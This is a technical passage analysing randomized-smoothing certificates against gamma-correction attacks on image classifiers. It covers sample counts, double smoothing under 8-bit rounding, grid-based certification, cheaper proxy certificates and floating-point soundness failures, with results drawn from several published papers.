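With α = 0.001, a thousand unanimous votes give a bound of 0.9931. Substituting α^(1/n) into the closed form for Rayleigh noise gives the ends of the widest possible certificate:

γ₁ = √(log₂(1/α) / n)

γ₂ = √(log₂(1/(1 − α^(1/n))))

The table shows this ceiling for α = 0.001, next to the ceiling for Gaussian noise on log γ with the same spread, 0.64.

| Copies (n) | p_A if all agree | Widest Rayleigh certificate | Widest Gaussian certificate |
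|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.841 | 0.50 to 1.63 | 0.53 to 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.32 to 1.98 | 0.38 to 2.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.10 to 2.68 | 0.21 to 4.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.03 to 3.24 | 0.13 to 7.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.01 to 3.72 | 0.09 to 11.52 |

Extra copies lower the bottom end of the Rayleigh certificate much faster than they raise the upper end. The lower end shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many copies divide it by ten. The upper end grows only as the square root of log n, and the same increase takes it from 2.68 to 3.72. Certifying γ = 1/4 takes at least 160 copies, while γ = 4 takes at least 453,000 and γ = 5 about 232 million. Accepting a higher error rate helps little, since raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 lifts the upper end only as much as 50% more copies would.

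Muravev and Petiushko report that their smoothed 50-layer network classified 63% of ImageNet images correctly with certificates covering 0.100 to 2.68, using 1,000 copies of each image and α = 0.001. This range is exactly the ceiling for 1,000 copies. A single vote for another class would have narrowed the certificate to between 0.115 and 2.60, so the 63% must count only images for which the network labelled all 1,000 copies correctly. This is an inference from the numbers; the paper does not mention the ceiling and describes the range as a random choice among those that Rayleigh smoothing could certify.

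The corresponding CIFAR-10 range, 0.154 to 2.44, matches the certificate for 995 votes out of 1,000. The 81% reported for CIFAR-10 therefore includes images with up to five wrong votes, while the ImageNet figure includes only images with none.

Whether a thousand votes are unanimous depends partly on chance. An image with a true p_A of 0.999 gets a unanimous vote only 37% of the time, and one with 0.9999 gets it 90% of the time. With 100,000 copies, almost any image with a p_A above 0.995 would get a certificate covering the same range, so the network's certified accuracy over that range is probably higher than 63%.

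### Counting forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network on one image. Smoothing over gamma alone takes n passes, plus a smaller batch to choose the leading class. Stored images require double smoothing because, after rounding, two successive gamma corrections no longer combine exactly into one. The defender draws n_γ gamma factors, then classifies n_ε noisy copies of each resulting image and takes the most common label. This takes many more passes, n_ε · n_γ in total.

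| Method and dataset | Copies | Forward passes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, one layer, ImageNet (Korzh and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 s |
| Gamma, two layers, CIFAR-10 (Muravev and Petiushko) | 20 × 50 or 40 × 50 | 1,000 or 2,000 | not given |
| Rotation, one layer, CIFAR-10 (Fischer and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.95 s |
| Rotation, two layers, CIFAR-10 (Fischer and colleagues) | 50 × 15,000 | 750,000 | 90 s |
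| Rotation, two layers, CIFAR-10 (Fischer and colleagues) | 200 × 15,000 | 3,000,000 | 351 s |
| Rotation, two layers, ImageNet (Fischer and colleagues) | 50 × 2,500 | 125,000 | 100 s |

The one-layer rotation classifier is fast, but it gives no guarantee because it doesn't account for interpolation errors. Rotation takes 750,000 passes and gamma takes 2,000, partly because the inner layer has to tolerate larger errors for rotation. Muravev and Petiushko allow for an ℓ2 error of at most 0.22. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25, 50 unanimous inner votes certify a radius of 0.28, which is just enough. Fischer and colleagues allow for an error of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, with pixel noise of 0.3 and a stricter error rate for each inner vote. This takes at least 272 unanimous votes, and more if the network makes any mistakes.

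The number of outer votes also limits the range that can be certified. In the realistic setting, Muravev and Petiushko subtract an allowance for inner-layer errors from p_A. With α = 0.001, this allowance is 0.111, and 40 unanimous outer votes certify only 0.67 to 1.38. If even one of the 40 votes went to another class, the certified range would no longer cover the 0.71 to 1.33 they tested. By the same formula, 20 unanimous votes would certify 0.863 to 1.145. That is slightly narrower than the 0.86 to 1.15 they report for 20 copies, so they may have subtracted slightly less than the formula implies.

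Fischer and colleagues raised the number of outer copies, n_γ, from 50 to 200 on CIFAR-10, which increased certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° from 19% to 25%. A 30° certificate tolerates one vote for another class with 50 copies and 18 with 200. For small rotations, where certification is less demanding, the gain was smaller, from 28% to 30% at 10°.

In the one-layer rotation experiments, producing the rotated copies took longer than running the network on them. If the defender also bounds the interpolation error separately for each image, this adds about 82 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Gamma correction should be faster to apply than rotation, because it changes each pixel value independently.

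With one exception, the proof technique makes almost no difference to the running time. Korzh and colleagues timed the certification of 500 ImageNet images against gamma correction, using 1,000 copies of each. Their path method took 1,450 seconds and the closed form of Muravev and Petiushko took 1,470. The path method also needs 3.4 seconds of set-up, once for each network and transformation. For contrast combined with brightness, set-up takes 170 seconds and certification 1,350, compared with 1,675 for the method of Li and colleagues. The exception is brightness combined with translation, at 2,905 seconds against 1,500, and Korzh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

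Attacking a smoothed classifier to check its certificates multiplies the computation again, because every altered picture needs its own vote. Muravev and Petiushko raised and lowered γ in steps of 0.01 until the label changed. For some classifiers they used steps of 0.1 to find the upper end, and they skipped the test on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

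Users often want to know only whether the certificate covers a fixed range, such as halving and doubling γ. With Rayleigh noise, this requires p_A above 0.9375, which 108 unanimous votes suffice to establish at α = 0.001. If the first 108 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label, drawing 100,000 would mostly refine the estimate of p_A.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) turns this into a procedure with several stages, each of which draws a new batch much larger than the last. At each stage, the procedure certifies the radius if the batch gives enough evidence, gives up if an upper confidence bound on p_A suggests that more sampling would not help, and otherwise moves on to the next stage. If the last stage is also inconclusive, it abstains. Each stage could issue a false certificate, so the stages have to split the allowed error rate. For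 a halving and doubling of γ, giving each of two stages an error rate of 0.0005 raises the minimum first batch from 108 copies to 118.

An ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If the defender recalculates it after every small batch and stops at the first favourable result, a temporary run of luck is more likely to produce a false certificate.

Li and colleagues use this kind of stopping rule, which they call progressive sampling, for rotation and scaling, where they have to certify many altered versions of each picture. For each version, the method draws noisy copies in batches and stops as soon as the bound is high enough. If one version fails, the method abandons the whole picture, which can only lose a certificate. The proof does not establish the stated error rate of 0.1% when the method stops early on success, because the published procedure divides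 the error rate among the versions but not among the repeated checks. With up to 10,000 copies in batches of 128, there can be 79 checks, and adding up their error rates gives a worst case of 7.9%. The true rate is probably far lower, since the checks share most of their samples.

Confidence sequences solve this problem because their bounds hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the defender can stop sampling at any time. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares them with the staged procedure for Gaussian pixel noise on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image is certifiable at a given ℓ2 radius.

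| Radius | Staged procedure | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

The time saved was somewhat smaller. The time per image fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds at a radius of 0.5, and from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds at a radius of 2.

If sampling stops early, the defender does not learn the exact extent of the certificate. A picture that passes the test for γ from 0.5 to 2 might be safe up to γ = 3. Measuring p_A precisely takes many more copies than comparing it with a threshold. One of the confidence sequences in the same paper needed 197,628 copies to confine a probability to an interval of width 0.01.

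The savings are for pixel noise, but the statistical method uses only the number of votes for A, so it would apply unchanged to gamma correction with any smoothing distribution.

### Fitting the number of copies to the image

A user who does want the full extent of each certificate can still use fewer copies on some pictures, because extra copies widen some certificates much more than others. For a picture with a true p_A of 0.95, a typical run certifies 0.49 to 1.64 with 100 copies and 0.34 to 1.93 with 1,000. Using 100,000 copies widens this range only to 0.28 to 2.06, and an unlimited number would give 0.27 to 2.08. For a picture with a p_A of 0.9999, going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies typically raises the upper end from 2.68 to 3.47.

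*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses this difference for Gaussian pixel noise. The method first takes a small sample to get a rough interval for p_A. It then finds the smallest number of copies that, for every p_A in that interval, reduces the certified radius by no more than a user-chosen amount compared with a full-sized sample.

For gamma correction, the rule would need a new measure of loss, because sampling affects the two ends of a certificate differently. A user worried mainly about darkening would set a limit on the loss at the upper end, and the method would then use most of its copies on the pictures the network classifies most confidently.

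Reusing votes from a closely related classifier can also reduce sampling. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a surrogate estimator of the certified radius, points out that both reuse and image-specific budgets still require running the base classifier on noisy copies of every new picture. Lin and colleagues likewise find that existing ways to speed up certification depend on extensive sampling or extra assumptions about training.

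### Predicting the vote with a second network

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, avoid drawing a large sample at test time. They label 100,000 noisy copies of each training picture with the base classifier and train a second network to predict each class's share of the votes from the clean picture. For a new picture, they multiply the predicted shares by 100,000 and feed the result into the usual Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a real count.

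Predicting the vote took 18 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the size of the second network, whereas drawing 100,000 copies took 11.5 seconds. The paper reports a speed-up of nearly 600 times. But the method also runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to check the leading class. Ordinary smoothing with 100 copies took 39 milliseconds, so the 18 milliseconds probably don't include this step, and the real speed-up may be closer to 200 times. Collecting the votes for training took another 180 to 190 hours.

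Using a network to predict the count, instead of sampling, removes the guarantee, because the Clopper–Pearson formula accounts for chance variation in a real sample but not for the network's errors. With pixel noise of 0.25 and 0.5, the predicted radius exceeded the sampled one on 19% to 23% of test images, by 27% to 37% on average. Some of these larger radii may still be safe, because the sampled radius is itself a cautious estimate, but the user can't tell which ones.

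This problem does not show up in average results, because overestimates on some images offset underestimates on others. With noise of 0.5, the smallest second network gave a certified accuracy of 43.1% at a radius of 0.5, and real sampling gave 42.7%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method only on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian pixel noise. Under Rayleigh noise, small errors in a high p_A would matter a good deal. Predicting 0.99 when the true value is 0.98 raises the upper end from 2.38 to 2.58.

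### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also replaces the large sample, but proves a limit on the resulting errors. Its proxy certificate adds noise to the picture once, runs the base classifier on the result, and approves the picture if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the method runs ordinary smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled pictures and notes which ones it fails to certify. Only pictures that smoothing fails to certify can lead to false approvals, where the proxy approves a picture whose label an attack has changed. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps approvals of such pictures rare enough. With a tolerance of 5%, on average at most 5% of future pictures will have their label changed and still be approved, even if an attacker alters every picture.

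On ImageNet, with Gaussian pixel noise of 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, this cut the number of forward passes from 2,000 to 51, 50 of which choose the label by majority vote. The share of images certified fell from 70% to 56%. In a second mode, the system runs full smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an image. This certified 72% of images, slightly more than smoothing alone because the proxy falsely approves some, but it needed 829 passes on average, only 2.4 times fewer than full smoothing.

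The 5% is an average over pictures and doesn't apply to any particular one. The error rate can be higher for a rare class or a type of picture on which the network is overconfident. The limit also depends on future pictures, before any attack, resembling those used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large datasets, where a small known error rate may be tolerable.

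The number of calibration pictures also limits the radius the method can certify. The 5% limit on false approvals has to hold after an attack, so the rate on unaltered pictures must be lower. It must be below 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, below 0.41% for 0.5, and below 0.083% for 0.75. As a safety margin, the formula always counts one extra false approval, so 500 calibration pictures cannot establish a rate below 0.2%, and the basic version therefore certifies nothing at a radius of 0.75. A version that samples heavily during calibration reaches that radius and still needs only one pass to certify each picture afterwards.

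Zargarbashi and colleagues tested their method on pixel noise and text edits, but not on gamma correction. Their theorem allows other kinds of smoothing, so one can calculate the limit for Rayleigh noise. For a darkening attack, the rate on unaltered pictures must be below 0.05^(γ²). At γ = 2, this limit is about six in a million, which would require about 160,000 calibration pictures. With 500 pictures, the basic version could cover γ only from about 0.20 to 1.44.

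## From exact arithmetic to stored images: the loss of certified accuracy

The Rayleigh certificates assume that an attacker supplies the image x^γ at full numerical precision. In practice, the attacker saves the image to a file, and ordinary image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255. When Muravev and Petiushko accounted for this rounding on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 81% to between 13% and 33%, even though they tested much narrower ranges of γ.

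### How rounding breaks composition

A dark pixel at level 5 has a value of 5/255, or about 0.02. Gamma correction with γ = 2 turns this into 0.0004, about a tenth of one level, and the file stores it as 0. Even if the defender then draws β = 0.5, which would undo the attack exactly without rounding, the pixel stays black.

The same happens to every level from 1 to 11. Levels 12 to 19 all become level 1, which the power 0.5 then maps to level 16. Darkening with γ = 2 reduces the 256 levels to 192. Lightening with γ = 0.5 also leaves 192, but it merges only bright neighbours such as 253 and 254, and undoing it returns every value to within one level of the original. Rounding therefore causes much larger errors after darkening than after lightening.

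Milder attacks cause errors too. With γ = 1.33, levels 1 and 2 become 0. If the defender then draws β = 0.5, a value that started at level 2 should end near level 10 but stays at 0.

### The conversion error

Let G_γ now stand for gamma correction followed by rounding to 8 bits. Muravev and Petiushko define the conversion error as the difference between applying the two corrections in turn and applying their product once:

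ε(β, γ, x) = G_β(G_γ(x)) − G_{βγ}(x)

The difference has one component for every colour value, and its ℓ2 norm measures how far apart the two pictures are.

Rounding alone moves a value by at most half a level. If the errors are spread evenly over that interval, their standard deviation is 1/√12 of a level, or about 0.0011. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of colour values gives the ℓ2 norm of the rounding error for a whole image, which is roughly 0.06 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 0.44 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. With 16 bits per colour channel, the ImageNet figure would be 0.0017.

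The conversion error is usually larger than this because it involves up to three roundings: one by the attacker, one by the defender, and one in the single correction used for comparison. Three independent errors of 0.06 would combine to about 0.11. The defender's correction can also magnify the attacker's rounding error. With β = 0.5, a small error in a pixel whose value is 0.02 grows by a factor of 3.5. The effect is even larger for near-black pixels. If 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image start at level 2, those values alone produce an error of 0.22 when γ = 1.33 and β = 0.5.

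Muravev and Petiushko estimate an upper bound E on the error by sampling. They fix a range Γ of possible attacks and sample random pairs of an image and a defender's draw β. For each pair, they consider the largest ℓ2 error that any γ in Γ can cause, and they choose E to exceed this error for 90% of pairs. This gives E = 0.18 for γ from 0.86 to 1.15, and E = 0.22 for γ from 0.71 to 1.33.

### Smoothing twice

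Fischer and colleagues devised the remedy, double smoothing, for rotation. The Rayleigh theorem requires only that the classifier inside the vote give the two pictures in the definition of ε the same label, even if the pictures differ. If that classifier's label provably holds within an ℓ2 distance of E, an error smaller than E can't affect the vote, and composition holds for labels even though it fails for pixels.

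For gamma correction, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the attack range Γ and estimate E.
2. Draw 20 or 40 gamma factors from the Rayleigh distribution and apply each one to the picture. These are the outer copies.
3. For each outer copy, make 50 inner copies with Gaussian pixel noise of σ = 0.25. Take their majority label, provided that the ℓ2 certificate reaches E.
4. Use the resulting labels to compute a lower bound on p_A, then subtract an allowance ρ for errors in the earlier steps. Add the same allowance to p_B.
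5. Compute the Rayleigh certificate and cut off any part outside Γ, because the estimate of E covers only attacks in that range.

The allowance adds up three ways in which an inner label could be wrong:

ρ = α + (1 − q_E) + α_E

Here α is the error rate of an inner vote, q_E = 0.9 is the share of cases in which the conversion error stays below E, and α_E = 0.01 is the chance that the estimate of E is wrong. With α = 0.001, ρ is 0.111, and with α = 0.01 it is 0.12. Most of ρ comes from the 10% of cases in which the conversion error may exceed E.

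A larger E would reduce the allowance. If E covered 99% of cases, ρ would be 0.021, and 40 unanimous outer votes would certify γ from 0.53 to 1.57 instead of 0.67 to 1.38. But the inner classifier would then have to withstand a larger error, and 50 inner copies can't certify a radius above 0.28. Fischer and colleagues chose values of E for rotation large enough that on most pictures the error exceeds E for at most one draw in a thousand. They therefore subtract very little from p_A but need many more inner copies.

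The inner layer raises the share of noisy copies that must agree from 50% to 81%, even with unlimited sampling, because its certificate must hold when the whole rounding error, up to 0.22 for the larger value of E, lies in the most harmful direction. If the rounding errors were independent, they would move the picture by only about 0.001 in any one direction. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 picture an ℓ2 distance of about 14, over sixty times the larger value of E, so rounding would rarely change the prediction of a network that classifies such noisy pictures reliably.

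### Results on CIFAR-10

Muravev and Petiushko report these results for ResNet-20, counting only certificates that cover the whole range.

| Setting | Range of γ | Inner copies | Outer copies | α | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | 0.154 to 2.44 | none | 1,000 | 0.001 | 81% |
| Realistic | 0.71 to 1.33 | 50 | 40 | 0.001 | 13% |
| Realistic | 0.71 to 1.33 | 50 | 40 | 0.01 | 20% |
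| Realistic | 0.86 to 1.15 | 50 | 20 | 0.001 | 18% |
| Realistic | 0.86 to 1.15 | 50 | 40 | 0.01 | 33% |

The true gap is larger than it looks, because the idealised range is 4.4 times as wide as 0.71 to 1.33 on a logarithmic scale. Any image certified for the wider range is also certified for the narrower one, so idealised accuracy on the narrower range is at least 81%. At α = 0.001, storing images in 8 bits therefore lowers certified accuracy by at least 68 percentage points.

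The changes covered are also small. With γ from 0.86 to 1.15, a mid-grey value of 0.5 stays between 0.45 and 0.55. Even for this range, the best result certifies the correct label for only one-third of the test images.

The paper gives no realistic result for ImageNet, where plain rounding noise is seven times as large as on CIFAR-10.

### Where the accuracy goes

Muravev and Petiushko say accuracy drops because they could draw far fewer gamma samples and because the base classifier has to withstand pixel noise. The allowance ρ in their formulas is another cause. No experiment varies these factors one at a time. In the wider realistic range, only α differs between the results of 13% and 20%. In the narrower range, both α and the number of outer copies change, so the gain from 18% to 33% could come from either.

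We can do part of the separation by calculation. The next table gives the share of outer votes that class A needs for a certificate from 0.71 to 1.33 at α = 0.001.

| Outer copies | Without the allowance | With ρ = 0.111 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 86% |
| 40 | 93% | 100% |

With 40 copies and the allowance, every vote must go to A. With 20 copies, even a unanimous vote falls just short of certifying the range 0.86 to 1.15, so the formula implies a certified accuracy of zero, but the paper reports 18%. One more copy would have removed the mismatch.

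The same arithmetic applies to the inner votes if each vote must reach a radius of E under the usual Clopper–Pearson bound. The table below shows how much disagreement each setting allows.

| Range of γ | α | Outer votes A can lose | Inner votes A can lose | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 to 1.33 | 0.001 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 50 | 13% |
| 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.001 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 50 | 18% |
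| 0.71 to 1.33 | 0.01 | 1 of 40 | 3 of 50 | 20% |
| 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.01 | 4 of 40 | 4 of 50 | 33% |

Raising α increases the tolerance for disagreement in both layers, which raises certified accuracy but also makes false certificates more likely. Muravev and Petiushko likewise attribute the higher accuracy to fewer abstentions in both layers.

The last row shows that most of the loss must come from the inner layer. In the idealised setting, 81% of the pictures had a p_A of at least 0.984, since their certificates covered 0.154 to 2.44. If the inner labels were equally reliable, A would almost never lose more than four of 40 outer votes. Practically all of these pictures would then keep a certificate for 0.86 to 1.15, giving a certified accuracy of about 81% even with 40 copies and the full allowance. The reported figure is 33%, so the inner layer must account for roughly 48 points of the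 loss.

For the range 0.71 to 1.33, the same calculation gives an expected accuracy of at least 70% at α = 0.01, compared with the reported 20%. At α = 0.001, where every outer vote must go to A, the expected accuracy is at least 42%, compared with the reported 13%. The small number of outer copies and the allowance have a larger effect at α = 0.001, but the inner layer still lowers accuracy by about 29 points or more.

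Gamma correction and pixel noise are also harder to handle together than separately. A Rayleigh draw of β = 0.25 turns pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.80 and 0.88. Noise with σ = 0.25 is then three times as large as the difference between them. About 4% of draws are this small, but a batch of 40 contains at least one 82% of the time. If the outer vote must be unanimous, one failure on such a copy loses the certificate.

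Sampling also causes part of the inner loss. For E = 0.22 and α = 0.001, 49 of the 50 inner copies (98%) have to agree. With 1,000 inner copies, the requirement would fall to about 85%. If the number of outer copies stayed at 40, this would take 40,000 forward passes per picture, or about five seconds at the speed of the rotation experiments by Fischer and colleagues. Adding inner copies therefore looks more promising than adding outer ones.

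### The same loss for rotation

Rotation provides outside evidence of this loss, with much larger samples. Image rotations also fail to compose exactly, but because of interpolation. When Fischer and colleagues smoothed over the angle alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 30° rose from 26% to 85%. With the inner layer that a valid certificate requires, certified accuracy at 30° was only 19% to 25%.

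The experiments used 15,000 inner copies for each outer copy, so a shortage of samples can't explain these low figures. Most of the loss was already present at a rotation of 0°, where certified accuracy was 31% with 50 outer copies and 32% with 200. The base classifier, trained to withstand noise and rotation, labelled only 56% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91% for an ordinary network.

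Fischer and colleagues conclude that the base classifier's resistance to pixel noise limits their method most. As evidence, they compare ImageNet with Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class version with images of the same size. With the same error bound of E = 1.35, certified accuracy at 30° was 6% on ImageNet and 50% on Restricted ImageNet. Both figures apply only to random attacks, because they estimated the error from ten random angles instead of bounding it over the whole range.

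Rotation is only partly comparable to gamma correction, because it requires a larger share of the inner copies to agree. On CIFAR-10, E was 0.55 and the pixel noise had σ = 0.3, so about 97% of the copies had to agree, even with 15,000 of them. For gamma correction, the requirement falls to 81% as the sample grows. More inner sampling could therefore help gamma correction considerably, even though rotation results were still poor with it.

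Estimating the error separately for each test image slightly improved the results for rotation. The average E on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.55 to 0.34, which allowed a lower pixel noise of σ = 0.2. With 50 outer copies, certified accuracy at 30° rose from 19% to 22%.

### Certifying a grid of pictures

Li and colleagues reached 63.6% for the same range of rotations on CIFAR-10, against this 22%. Their method, called TSS-DR, is the one they also use for scaling, and it doesn't rely on composition:

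1. Rotate the original picture by many evenly spaced angles.
2. Apply ordinary smoothing with Gaussian pixel noise to each rotated picture. Check that the label is the same every time, and find the smallest certified ℓ2 radius, R.
3. Find an upper bound M on the distance between any rotated picture in the range and the nearest picture on the grid.
4. If R is greater than M, the label is safe at every angle in the range.

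The angle is never random. The pixel noise only has to cover the differences between neighbouring images on the grid, so a finer grid allows weaker noise.

The third step needs a proof because each gap contains infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues place a second, finer set of angles inside each gap and measure how far the pictures at those angles are from the grid. They then add a margin based on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. The network does not have to run on these finer pictures, so they require little computation. With 556 grid angles and 200 finer points per gap, computing M for a CIFAR-10 picture took less than two seconds on ten processes.

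For rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, the method needed pixel noise of only σ = 0.05. Its classifier labelled 82.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the double-smoothed classifier with σ = 0.2 had a certified accuracy of only 35% at 0°. The grid-certified classifier's accuracy under attacks was 69.2%, less than six percentage points above its certified accuracy. Certification took 141 seconds per image.

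Training differed between the two papers, so the method alone may not explain the whole 42-point lead. The certificates of Li and colleagues also exclude the error from saving the rotated image in 8 bits, whereas the values of E for double smoothing include it. Another of their experiments suggests how much including this error would lower certified accuracy. For rotations of up to 30° combined with brightness changes of up to 20%, certified accuracy was 61.4%. It fell to 55.2% when they also allowed an arbitrary change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.05, slightly less than that of plain rounding noise.

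On ImageNet the gain was smaller. The method needed pixel noise of σ = 0.5, and certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° was 30.4%. When Li and colleagues halved the noise, certified accuracy fell to 9.8% because the radii became too small. When they doubled it, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 46.2% to 32.2%, and certified accuracy fell to 20.0%.

### Would a grid help gamma correction?

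The grid method works for any transformation that changes pixel values continuously, including gamma correction, though neither Li and colleagues nor Muravev and Petiushko test it on that. Muravev and Petiushko mention the method as an option for resizing, but object that it can't exploit asymmetry because it uses no distribution over the transformation parameter. This objection is weak, because a grid can cover an asymmetric range directly. A user who expects more lightening than darkening could place the grid points between 0.25 and 1.5.

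The distance bound M is easier to find for gamma correction than for rotation. Let y = x^γ be a pixel value after the attack. A small change d in log γ changes y by about d · y · log y. For y between 0 and 1, the size of y · log y is never more than 1/e, or about 0.37. The ℓ2 distance between two gamma-corrected versions of a picture with N colour values is therefore at most

(√N / e) · |log γ − log γ′|

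For CIFAR-10, √N / e is about 20.4, so neighbouring grid points can be up to 0.0049 apart in log γ while every picture stays within 0.05 of the grid. Covering γ from 0.71 to 1.33 then needs about 130 points, and the idealised range from 0.154 to 2.44 needs about 560, similar to the number in the rotation example.

Rounding also becomes easier to handle. The defender applies no second gamma correction to the attacked picture, so the attacker's rounding error is not magnified. Each value moves by at most half a level, which limits the ℓ2 error to 0.109 for every CIFAR-10 picture and every γ. Because this bound is proven, there is no need to estimate E or subtract ρ from p_A.

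The certified radius around each grid picture would have to exceed 0.05 + 0.109, or about 0.16. With pixel noise of σ = 0.12, this requires a p_A of 0.91. If a total error rate of 0.001 is divided among the 130 grid points, about 120 noisy copies of each picture would be enough, provided the network classifies them all the same way. The whole grid would then need at least about 16,000 forward passes, eight times the 2,000 used in the double smoothing experiments.

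The certified accuracy is harder to predict. The closest comparison is scaling by up to 30% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also used noise of σ = 0.12 there and certified 58.8% of images. Adding brightness changes of up to 30% lowered this to 54.2%, and also allowing ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.05 lowered it to 51.2%. If networks handle gamma correction about as well as these changes, a grid might certify around half of stored CIFAR-10 images for γ from 0.71 to 1.33, compared with 13% to 20% for double smoothing.

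ImageNet would remain difficult because its pictures have 49 times as many colour values, which raises the worst-case rounding error to 0.76. Adding a grid distance of 0.24 would bring the required radius to 1.0. At that radius, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 37% on pictures without gamma correction. A finer grid would reduce the 0.24, but the 0.76 comes from the file format and would stay unless someone proved a tighter bound for individual pictures.

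## What a certificate guarantees, and when exhaustive checking can replace sampling

Researchers measure certified accuracy on test images whose unaltered versions they have, but a classifier in use receives only a picture that someone may already have altered. Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. A distributional guarantee is a score on a test set that should also hold, on average, for new images from the same source. An individual guarantee is that one received picture gets the same label its unaltered version would have had. Both can carry some chance of error from sampling, whereas a deterministic guarantee carries none.

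### Working back from an altered picture

For pixel noise, one certificate serves both purposes. If a received image has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.3 and the attacker changed it by less than 0.3, the original lies within that radius and the classifier gives it the same label.

For gamma correction, the direction of the change matters. Suppose an attacker raises an image to the power a, and the certificate for the altered image covers exponents from 0.39 to 1.82. Raising the altered image to the power 1/a recovers the original, so the two images have the same label if 1/a lies between 0.39 and 1.82, or equivalently if a lies between 0.55 and 2.56.

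Taking reciprocals reverses the skew of the Rayleigh certificate, so for a received picture the certificate covers more darkening than lightening. A user who needs individual guarantees against lightening might therefore prefer inverse Rayleigh noise. Log-normal noise avoids this skew because taking reciprocals leaves its ranges unchanged.

The certificate doesn't reveal a, so the user needs some other reason to believe that the attack stayed within the range.

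Rounding makes individual guarantees much harder, because several originals can produce the same received image. With attacks of up to γ = 1.33, a black pixel in the received image may originally have had level 0, 1 or 2. Fischer and colleagues handle this for rotation by computing the set of all originals that could have produced the received image and bounding the error over that set. Muravev and Petiushko describe this option for gamma correction but report only distributional results for stored images.

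### One probability for images and draws

Even the distributional guarantee for stored images has a gap. Double smoothing needs a bound E on the conversion error, and the bound may fail for some images and some of the defender's random draws. Fischer and colleagues keep these two sources of failure apart:

P_x( P_β(error ≤ E) ≥ 1 − ρ_E ) = q_E

The inner probability is over the draws β for one image, and the outer one is over images. For a share q_E of images, the bound therefore fails on at most a share ρ_E of draws. Muravev and Petiushko use a single probability over both:

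P_{x,β}(error ≤ E) = 0.9

They then subtract the missing 0.1 from p_A for every image. This is correct if the bound fails on 10% of the draws for each image. But the joint probability is also 0.9 if the bound always holds for nine images in ten and never holds for the tenth. The tenth image's certificate is then unsupported, because all its inner labels could be wrong.

Failures probably cluster in this way, since near-black pixels cause the largest errors. For example, a CIFAR-10 picture with a very dark background might have 1,000 of its 3,072 colour values at level 2. An attack of γ = 1.29 would turn these values into 0, and the defender's correction would leave them at 0. A single correction by the product βγ would leave them at level 2 or above whenever β is below 0.82. The two resulting pictures would then differ by an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.25, which exceeds the bound of 0.22.

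This happens on 37% of draws, nearly four times the 10% that the formula allows. If the allowance equaled this picture's failure rate, even 40 unanimous outer votes would give a lower bound on p_A of about 0.46, which is too low for any certificate.

The label of this picture may well be safe, since a change of two levels in a dark background wouldn't alter most networks' predictions, but the published formula doesn't prove it. The joint figure does imply that at most a fifth of images can have a failure rate of one half or more. To get the stronger statement of Fischer and colleagues, one could group the existing samples by image and count the images with a low enough failure rate.

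### What smoothing adds to training

Muravev and Petiushko also tested robustness in practice. On CIFAR-10, they compared a smoothed classifier with a network of the same design that was trained on gamma-corrected images but ran only once per image. This network was almost as robust as the smoothed classifier under increasingly strong gamma corrections. They conclude that smoothing provides certificates but requires extra computation and hardly changes the robustness that training has already produced.

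The thousand or more extra forward passes therefore provide a proof of robustness. If another method could prove that the augmented network is robust, gamma correction would not need smoothing.

### Proofs that computer arithmetic can break

The smoothing theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) presents a classifier that exploits this difference. It takes a pixel value, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the original value.

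With exact arithmetic, the answer would always be class 1. In floating-point arithmetic, numbers produced by adding noise to 210/255 almost always come back from the round trip unchanged, but numbers produced by adding noise to 0 do so only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing therefore certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier gives the other class at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

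The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier with certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image has an altered version within a distance of 1 that receives a different label. The proof fails because it requires noisy copies of two neighbouring images to overlap heavily, but their last digits almost always differ, so a classifier that reads those digits can tell the two sets of copies apart.

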